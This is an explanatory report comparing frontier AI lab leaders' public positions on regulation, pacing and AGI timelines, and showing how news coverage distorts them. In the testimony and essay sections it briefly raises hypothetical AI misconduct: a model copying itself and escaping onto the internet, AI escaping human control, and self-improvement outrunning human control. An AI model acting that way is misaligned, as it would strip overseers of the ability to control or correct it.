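# What the heads of frontier AI labs disagree about, and how news reports and summaries hide it

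## The leaders, their companies and their own words

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay about slowing the development of the most capable AI systems. In it he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). Two days later VandeHei and Allen (2026) covered that essay and others published the same day in a column for the news site Axios, headlined "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!"

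The headline has some basis. Amodei does want to slow down, and he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. VandeHei and Allen also listed the measures he put to Congress. But their opening sentence describes the companies as "begging to be slowed down or stopped", and their column never mentions that Amodei had argued against stopping.

Anthropic is one of a few frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The leaders of these labs write essays, give interviews, testify to legislatures and post on social media about what AI will do and how governments should treat it. Most lawmakers and voters learn of those views second-hand, often from reports that show the leaders either as all agreeing or as rivals trading insults. Five leaders matter most for the years from 2023 to the end of November 2026, and each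 has business interests to protect.

### Five leaders and their companies

**Sam Altman** is chief executive of OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, who often signs statements with him, is its president. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, sells subscriptions, and charges businesses and programmers for access to its models. It keeps the parameters of its leading models private, though in 2025 it also released two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, according to *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's account of its restructuring. Microsoft held about 27% of the business after the October 2025 restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. OpenAI also wants to sell shares to the public, and Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its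 IPO paperwork*, reported the first formal step on 8 June.

**Dario Amodei** left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and five colleagues to found Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models and does not publish their parameters. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) by the commentator Mowshowitz. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. His power comes instead from the voting arrangements described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before it first sells shares to the American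 public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. After reading the filing closely, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

**Demis Hassabis** co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold. On 5 August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Hassabis still heads Isomorphic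 Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, and advises both Pichai and Kavukcuoglu (9to5Google, *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*). When he talks about the future of AI after August 2026, he therefore speaks as a senior strategist, while Kavukcuoglu oversees the next Gemini model.

Google uses Google DeepMind's Gemini models in its search, advertising and cloud businesses, and advertising still brings in most of Alphabet's revenue. Google keeps Gemini's parameters private and releases a smaller open-weight family, Gemma. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares with ten votes each, which have long given them a majority of the votes. Alphabet has also invested in a competitor, Anthropic, so Google would lose money too if a rule hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author,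 reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic stock at the time of the listing.

**Mark Zuckerberg** founded Facebook and is chair and chief executive of its parent, Meta. Advertising on Facebook and Instagram brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue. Meta began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and it had less to lose by doing so than a company that earns its money by selling access to a model. Other shareholders have little control over Zuckerberg because his own shares carry a majority of the votes.

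**Elon Musk** founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Musk runs and controls, took over xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, raising $75 billion, according to CBS News. SpaceX therefore earns money from Grok subscriptions as well as launch contracts and satellite internet. xAI has released the weights of some older Grok models. Musk also helped found OpenAI and sued it and Altman in 2024, which is relevant to his remarks about either.

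### Terms

*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though each leader sets the threshold differently. Amodei prefers the term *powerful AI*, which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks. One route to it is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems.

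Several proposals concern who can inspect a lab. In *third-party evaluation*, people outside the company test its models or practices. An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who does this with continuing, employee-like access to unreleased models and internal decisions as well as finished products.

*Pacing* means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve so that safety work keeps up, without stopping development. A *pause* means stopping some or all training or release for a time. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei compared pacing to driving at 90 miles an hour when the company could drive at 200, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (ABC News, 2026). The two overlap, since a plan for pacing can include short stops. Under one of Amodei's proposals, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new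 model to develop the next. VandeHei and Allen fairly described this as a "pause", but Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as a whole.

Opponents of such plans often speak of *regulatory capture*, in which rules end up serving the large firms they are meant to restrain. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, made that charge against Amodei's November proposals. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot.

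### What each kind of statement can show

A *primary source* is a leader's own essay, post, testimony, full interview or transcript. *Secondary coverage* is material that restates primary sources, including news reports, newsletters, aggregator pages and AI-written summaries.

Sworn testimony ranks highest because a witness who knowingly lies under oath commits a crime, and the questioner can press when an answer is vague. It is good evidence of facts the witness knows and of the positions he will defend in public. It is much weaker evidence on forecasts, because nobody can prosecute an insincere guess about 2030. It may also leave out subjects that no one asks about.

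A securities filing has some of the same force, since investors can sue over misleading statements. But lawyers draft it for the company, so it is a poor guide to what any one leader thinks. Even careful readers can interpret the same filing in opposite ways. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, stressed Anthropic's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and thought the risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest any company had made before going public. Two days later Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Nolan was comparing the filing with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz seems to have been comparing it with what Anthropic's people say elsewhere.

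A signed essay is the best record of what a leader proposes, because the author chooses the words and has room for conditions and exceptions. But no interviewer is there to question the claims, and the essay is also corporate communication. When OpenAI announced that it had filed to go public, Altman published a long post on distributing AI broadly, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Amodei's November essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it he argues that a company can do more to move its rivals towards safer practices when it is in the lead, a conclusion that suits Anthropic's shareholders. He may be right, and he admits the drawback that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but a reader cannot tell from the essay how far the company's interest shaped his belief. Anthropic counts Amodei's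 reputation among the risks to its business, as Nolan noted, so his essays matter to its investors whatever he intends by them.

Joint signatures also make it harder to tell what each leader thinks. The byline of OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, names Altman, Brockman "and OpenAI". EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that in a New York Times interview twelve days earlier, Altman said he and Brockman agreed that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards. The essay is therefore evidence of what both men would sign, but not that they would choose the same safeguards if each wrote alone.

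A full transcript ranks a little below an essay as a source because the speaker has not weighed every word, and a slip can be mistaken for a policy. But it also includes the questions, the speaker's hedges and any replies to pushback. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, from March 2025, is a transcript that includes both the Council president's questions and Amodei's answers.

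Short posts are authentic and carry an exact date, so they are useful for establishing who backed what and when, but they leave out most of the conditions on that support. VandeHei and Allen reported that on 30 November Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on keeping humans in control of AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". This shows that he supports an international agreement, but not which balance he would accept or what he would give up for it.

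The reported remark comes last, because a journalist chose the sentence and readers seldom see its context. ABC News quoted Amodei as saying at the Nasdaq opening bell, "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems". Taken alone, that is an unconditional promise. Three weeks earlier, however, Mowshowitz had read the filing to mean that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators on its own but carry out the rest of its pacing plan only together with the industry. The company may have changed its position in the meantime. VandeHei and Allen, citing the November essay, noted that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Or Amodei may have meant something narrower than the quotation suggests, and only a longer record could settle the question.

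The ranking indicates how far to rely on a statement, but a weak source may still hold the only evidence. EconoTimes, for example, got the remark about Brockman second-hand, while the signed essay, which is the stronger source, gives no sign of the disagreement.

### When a disagreement is substantive

In this report, a disagreement is substantive if the two positions would lead a lawmaker or a lab to act differently in the same situation. Leaders can differ in tone, vocabulary or how much they dislike one another without disagreeing about anything a government could act on.

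If most labs accepted a set of limits and one refused, a lawmaker who followed Amodei might act differently from one who followed Altman and Brockman. Amodei says, in a line that VandeHei and Allen quoted, that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A lawmaker who agrees will draft a statute that lets the government block the holdout's training or release. Altman and Brockman proposed on the same day that labs agree on shared limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to one that did not. A lawmaker with only their essay to go on would have no penalty to write into the bill and might reasonably wait for the labs to settle terms among themselves.

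It passes by a smaller margin than the two texts suggest. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for national and international standards, and Altman had told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards, as Constantin recalled. In November, Altman and Brockman left the question of enforcement open, which is different from opposing a law.

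Amodei promised at the Nasdaq that Anthropic's systems "will remain under human control", and OpenAI has said it believes AI should "ensure that people remain in control of the future". Amodei is talking about control of the systems and OpenAI about control of where society goes, but this difference is too slight to pass the test. Preferring one sentence to the other would not change a bill or a lab's decision to go ahead with a training run. This does not prove that the two companies agree, because companies can use the same words to describe quite different plans, and the test has to compare the plans.

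A difference between two leaders' numerical estimates is also substantive only if it leads one of them to support a rule, or delay a model, that the other would not. Nolan gives Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity as between 10% and 25%. If another leader put it at 5%, the gap would make a good headline, but it would not be enough to show a substantive disagreement.

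## Calls for regulation in Senate testimony and California's safety bill, 2023–2025

The story that AI companies beg to be restrained predates the Axios headline by three and a half years. On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry. Senator Dick Durbin told them he could not recall large corporations coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and described their message as "stop me before I innovate again". Both remarks are in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript that Tech Policy Press published the same day.

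The two companies Durbin was addressing wanted different laws. Altman wanted a new federal agency to license powerful AI. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery whether there should be an agency, she answered, "I don't think so". IBM wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than the technology itself. Under later questioning, Montgomery acknowledged that a specialised agency might be needed in time.

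### What Altman proposed in May 2023

In his opening statement Altman said the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing for models above a threshold of capabilities. He became more definite when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman listed three:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
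2. The government would set safety standards, including "specific tests that a model has to pass" before deployment. His example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet.
3. Independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

This amounts to approval before release. Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should be licensed, and Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for it. When Senator Peter Welch compared the idea to the licensing and independent testing of a nuclear reactor, Altman called it "a great analogy".

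When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could license so vast a technology, Altman told her that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching AGI, which he said might take a long time. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what a law should cover, Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training. He preferred a threshold based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules. When Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Altman said that America might slow down so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", and that only large companies might be able to bear the regulatory burden. Marcus added regulatory capture to the list.

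Altman rejected a pause when Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he agreed with an open letter that Musk, Marcus and thousands of others had signed two months earlier. The letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months, but that the letter's frame was wrong because what mattered was audits and safety standards, "not a calendar clock pause". The rush transcript prints this answer under Hawley's name, so anyone who searches it for answers under Altman's name will miss one of his clearest refusals.

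Some reporters described Altman's proposal accurately. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* described the combination of licensing and testing before release. GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models. SecurityWeek reported that he mostly avoided specifics about his worst fear but later proposed safeguards against models that copy themselves.

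The headlines were less precise. Fortune ran the Associated Press story by O'Brien (2023) as *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) carried a headline that an agency was "needed ASAP". Both stories open with almost the same sentence, which accurately reports that Altman said government intervention would be critical. But "pleads" is closer to Durbin's language than to Altman's "might consider", and Altman had set no deadline. Someone could want an agency in place well before the models that need it, but Altman had told Hirono that current models did not need one.

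Sam Altman's support for regulation was already conditional in spring 2023. In late May, on a tour of Europe, he told reporters that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still being drafted. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, but Zuckerberg and Musk did not.

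The statement on extinction was kept short because, as the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times, a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. It names a danger and ranks it, but does not specify who should act, what they should do or what anyone should give up. A signatory could therefore favour licences, controls on chip exports, more safety research or a treaty. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had signed the March letter calling for a pause, while Altman had told the Senate two weeks before the statement that the letter was wrong. Both signed the statement without contradicting themselves.

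The statement is good evidence that three heads of frontier labs were willing to acknowledge the risk publicly, which was news at the time. It shows neither agreement nor disagreement about policy, if the test is whether a lawmaker would act differently.

### Amodei before the same subcommittee

Amodei testified on 25 July 2023, with Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, at a hearing on principles for regulation. Hendrix's transcript covers the session, and the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023) summarizes it. Amodei warned that AI could make it easier for malicious people to produce biological weapons. He recommended securing the AI supply chain, testing the most powerful models and having the government help pay for that testing.

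Amodei's middle recommendation went further than a summary of that length can show. He compared coming AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill if badly designed, and said new models should have to pass safety tests before the public could use them. Outside testers and government experts in national security would take part. He warned that the science of testing was in its infancy, so he asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards and measurements.

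Altman and Amodei differed in emphasis that summer. Altman's plan centred on an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, while Amodei put more weight on whether anyone yet knew how to run the tests. But both told senators that the most powerful models should have to pass some kind of check before release, and neither repeated this in testimony or lobbying over the next two years.

### California's SB 1047

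At the end of the May hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said that many industries tell Congress they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules". He thought the AI witnesses were different. California's safety bill later gave their companies specific rules to support or oppose.

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold above any model then on the market. Their developers would have had to:

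- write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut the model down;
- test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an independent auditor each year from 2026;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours, and protect employees who raised concerns.

Under SB 1047, the state's attorney general could sue companies that broke the rules. The bill did not require an official to approve a model before release, so it was milder than the scheme Altman had described to Kennedy. It otherwise resembled his scheme, with a threshold based on computing power, tests for dangerous abilities, outside audits and an exemption for small developers.

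OpenAI opposed California's safety bill. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models because they affect national security. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision of the bill. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that it had been proposed.

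Their charge has force, but Kwon's argument is defensible. Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023, and someone can want national rules while opposing a state's own. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI also endorsed a federal bill to establish in law the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST. But that bill relied on voluntary standards, and OpenAI did not propose a federal version of the binding duties in SB 1047. If it had objected only to a state setting the rules, it probably would have proposed one.

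Anthropic changed its position as the bill changed. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It asked them to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to limit the state's power to enforce safety practices before any harm had occurred. Under its proposal, companies would instead face liability in court if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. Legislators accepted many of these changes. On 21 August, the date of Kwon's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. He seemed to be telling Newsom that signing the bill would be acceptable, rather than urging him to sign it.

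Google and Meta objected to the bill in letters to Wiener. Meta's main complaint was that a developer who releases a model's weights cannot control what others do with them, so the bill would discourage open release. Policy staff signed these letters, so they are evidence of the companies' positions but only indirect evidence of what Hassabis and Zuckerberg thought. Musk gave his own view on 26 August, posting that it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill, because he had long favoured regulating AI like any other product that could endanger the public. The bill would have applied to both xAI and OpenAI, his opponent in court.

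Lab heads who signed the May 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, did not all support SB 1047. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed, but Altman's and Hassabis's companies opposed the bill, while Amodei gave it qualified support. Musk backed the bill, though he had not signed the statement. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, writing that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones used in risky settings might be as dangerous.

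### Altman returns to the Senate, May 2025

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025. Donald Trump was now president, and the hearing was about beating China. Its chair, Ted Cruz, opposed most AI regulation. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman's reply, "I think that would be disastrous", was the most quoted answer of the day.

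Cruz's question was leading. Few witnesses would defend a process that the chair had just described as heavy-handed, and a person could reject it and still want licences for a handful of the most powerful models. The European comparison was also loose, since the EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get a government licence before release. Cruz introduced the question by saying that SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", and nobody on the panel corrected him. Both houses of California's legislature had passed the bill before the governor vetoed it.

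Even so, Altman's position had moved. In 2023 he had proposed a narrow process in which an agency would set the tests and enforce them. He now had an obvious chance to distinguish that from a heavy-handed process, and he did not take it. He went on to say that he was nervous about "standards being set too early", and that government could make standards official once the industry had worked out what they should be. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, though Brad Smith of Microsoft added that industry usually drafts standards before NIST adopts them. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful."

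When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient for the moment, Altman answered "No" and added that some policy was good. He explained his change of position by saying he had grown more afraid that regulation could go too far "as I have learned more about how the world works". He told Senator Eric Schmitt that OpenAI staff had a standing joke about new products being "not available in the EU", because of the long process there before a release. Throughout the hearing he returned to the danger of competition with China. He had mentioned it to Welch in 2023 as a risk to manage while building a licensing agency, but by 2025 he was treating it as a reason to do without one.

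Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* compares the two appearances and includes a less flattering explanation, the guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The timing and his warm praise for Cruz's opening speech are consistent with that guess. But the timing is also consistent with the influence of his two years of dealing with European regulators, and the testimony is not enough to determine which mattered more.

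Schatz asked Altman whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden administration, which included outside testing before release. Altman's written answer, which the Senate Commerce Committee printed with the hearing, was that OpenAI "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent development. That sounds like a yes, but it doesn't say whether OpenAI still maintained the commitments. The company did answer the same question about a set of international commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul, writing that it "remains committed to fulfilling" them.

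Coverage of the 2025 hearing contained a different kind of error from the 2023 headlines. Tech Policy Press again published the hearing in full, and in the introduction to *Transcript*, Lima-Strong (2025) correctly pointed out the "notable shift in posture" since 2023 and accurately quoted the answer about NIST. But Lima-Strong also reported that Altman had called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, when Cruz had asked about government approval. OpenAI already vetted its own systems, and at the same hearing Altman told Senator John Hickenlooper that external testers were "a critical part of that process". He was not asked whether the law should require it. A reader who relied on the introduction would think he had rejected safety testing itself, though the full transcript was on the same page.

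The headline of Goldman's (2025) Fortune report, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, was more careful. It matches Altman's call for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" and does not imply that he opposes all regulation.

### Transparency laws and the ban on state rules

Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Altman had told Cruz's committee that complying with fifty sets of state rules would be very difficult and that he wanted one light federal framework. In March, OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for federal law to override state rules on AI.

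Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the New York Times on 5 June 2025. He accepted the worry that conflicting state laws could hold America back against China, but he called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so fast. He argued that it would leave the country with neither state nor national rules, since no federal law was expected soon. He proposed that Congress require frontier developers to publish how they test their models for serious risks and what they do about those risks. He said this federal standard could then replace the state laws.

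Altman and Amodei both eventually wanted a single national rule, but they disagreed about what should happen until Congress wrote one. The Senate faced that question in the summer, and on 1 July it voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. But in December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

California meanwhile passed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to his earlier SB 1047, which became law on 29 September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Wiener dropped the independent audits, and the law does not let California block the release of a dangerous model.

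Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to the governor in August asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to federal or European safety arrangements. After the signing, it welcomed the law as a step towards harmony with federal rules. Meta called it a positive step. The companies that had fought over SB 1047 accepted SB 53, mostly because it required them to disclose what several of them already published.

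New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that the company had no official position and worried about the effect on smaller firms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the condition that it be amended to be close to California's law, though with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the amended act.

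In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei explained why Anthropic had asked for so little. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape human control, but not exactly how those risks would appear or how best to test for them. Detailed rules written too early might miss the real dangers and create pointless work. Even in Anthropic's own safety policy, he wrote, a fixed list of requirements could lead to 95% of the effort going to measures that matter very little, and a statute would be harder to revise than a company policy. He therefore had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. Transparency would meanwhile produce the evidence for better laws later. He added that disclosure and similar measures "felt like all that was possible" politically while most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary technology.

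The explanation fits the 2024 letters and the 2025 article well, but it fits Amodei's own testimony less well. In July 2023, during the period when he says the risks were too unclear to require more than transparency, he asked the Senate for mandatory tests before release, using the same comparison with cars and aeroplanes that he uses in the essay. He may have changed his mind once Anthropic tried to write such tests for itself, since it published its first safety policy two months after the hearing. But the essay presents a consistent position, and it credits Anthropic with "helping to pass" RAISE without mentioning the company's earlier hesitation. Amodei supported mandatory testing in 2023, retreated to disclosure in 2024 and 2025, and returned to mandatory testing in the June essay, where he proposed that the government be able to block unsafe models.

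## When human-level AI will arrive: Davos, January 2026, and after

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that a government have the power to block unsafe models. How soon it needs that power depends on when dangerous models will exist. Amodei and Hassabis had compared their expectations on 20 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked the questions. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) summarizes the half-hour session of the same name.

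The World Economic Forum published a transcript produced with speech-recognition software, and Gee (2026) published a tidier one in *Letters #314/315*. The forecasts are the same in both, but one phrase about jobs differs.

### Two forecasts on one stage

Minton Beddoes began by reminding each man of an earlier prediction. Amodei had said that by 2026 or 2027 a model would match Nobel laureates in many fields and be able to do anything a person can. He answered that his prediction would probably not "turn out to be that far off". Later he estimated that AI "better than humans at everything" was one to two years away, "maybe a little longer than that". Hassabis had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He said he was "still on the same kind of timeline", but later spoke of "my timelines of like five to 10 years".

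| | Amodei | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | AI better than humans at everything | A system with all human cognitive abilities, and working robotics |
| **Date** | One to two years, perhaps a little longer | End of the decade; also "five to 10 years" |
| **Probability** | No figure, but hard to see it taking longer than "a few years" | 50% by the end of the decade |
| **Conditions** | Models that write code and do AI research speed up work on the next models | Researchers find one or two missing ingredients, or self-improvement works without people |
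| **Main obstacle** | How fast that loop closes, since chips and training still take time | Scientific invention, plus the slowness of experiments and hardware |

The loop in the table is recursive self-improvement. Amodei said some Anthropic engineers had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's work.

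Hassabis found self-improvement plausible for coding and mathematics, where answers can be checked quickly. Checking takes longer in chemistry, where a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction about it, and in robotics, where the hardware limits how fast a robot can move. He also thought that self-improvement might not work in some fields without AGI, in which case it could not be the route to AGI there. He doubted that current systems could come up with a new question or theory, which he considered much harder than solving a problem someone else had posed.

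Amodei said that his difference with Hassabis "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding". Asked what would have changed in a year, both named the progress of AI systems that build AI systems. Hassabis added two other lines of research in case self-improvement was not enough: world models, which predict how an environment will behave, and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends. They therefore disagreed about something that outsiders could partly observe over the following months.

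Hassabis's two figures do not fit together well. A 50% chance by the end of the decade puts half of the probability before the "five to 10 years" begins, because five years from the session is January 2031. He may have been speaking loosely, but a reporter who kept only the first figure would put his forecast around 2030, and one who kept only the second would put it nearer 2033.

Amodei offered no probability at Davos. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% confident that a "country of geniuses" would arrive within ten years, according to Frontier Voices, a site of machine-written summaries. That leaves a 10% chance that it takes longer than the upper end of Hassabis's range, which a reader who saw only "one to two years" would not guess.

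They also made different predictions about jobs. Amodei stood by his prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. He said the job losses could come later than the technology because businesses need time to replace people and workers move into other jobs. Hassabis expected some disruption to junior jobs in 2026 but thought that new and perhaps more valuable jobs would appear over the next five years, as they had after earlier inventions. He said the world would be in "uncharted territory" after AGI.

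Neither man wanted the faster timeline. Hassabis suggested that a slightly slower pace than even he expected would be better, though it would take coordination, and Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines." When Minton Beddoes pointed out that he could slow down, Amodei said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. His shorter forecast made it more urgent for him that America stop selling them chips. If it did, he said, the speed of development would be a question between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

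### What each leader is forecasting

Amodei defined powerful AI in writing later that month. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeated a definition from an earlier essay, with six parts:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing.
2. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including a keyboard, video and the internet.
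3. It can work alone for hours, days or weeks, and ask for clarification when it needs to.
4. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work separately or together.

He wrote that this could be "as little as 1–2 years away" or "considerably further out". The definition is narrower than what he said on stage, because powerful AI needs to excel only at work that someone can do through a screen, while an AI that is better than humans at everything would also have to be better at physical work such as plumbing.

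Hassabis said in another Davos talk that AGI has to match the whole range of human cognition, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Kahn (2026) reported the talk for Fortune in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in the autumn Hassabis proposed what he called the Einstein Test. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A model could fail this test even if it could write most of the world's software.

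So either event could come first. A data centre full of fast AI systems that are brilliant at programming and biology would meet Amodei's definition even if none of them could run a robot well or devise a theory like Einstein's. A single slow, expensive system that could do both might satisfy Hassabis, but it would not be the country of geniuses that Amodei describes.

Altman's usage is much looser. The Atlantic's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* reports that in an interview that winter he said "AGI kind of went whooshing by" and wanted to talk about superintelligence instead. Yet in another interview in early 2026 he said that a student then in the second year of university would "graduate to a world with AGI in it", which would put AGI about two years away. That quotation comes from a reader's time-stamped notes under a Substack post by Marcus, so it is weaker evidence than a transcript. Axios'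 *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that in July he told the "Relentless" podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". The singularity usually means a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself faster than people can understand or control. These remarks do not reveal any fixed threshold Altman may have in mind, and they give a lawmaker no date to plan around.

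Two days after the Amodei and Hassabis session, Musk told a Davos audience that AI might be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026, or by 2027 at the latest, and that it would be smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. In April 2024, he had expected AI to be smarter than any individual human in 2025, or at least within two years.

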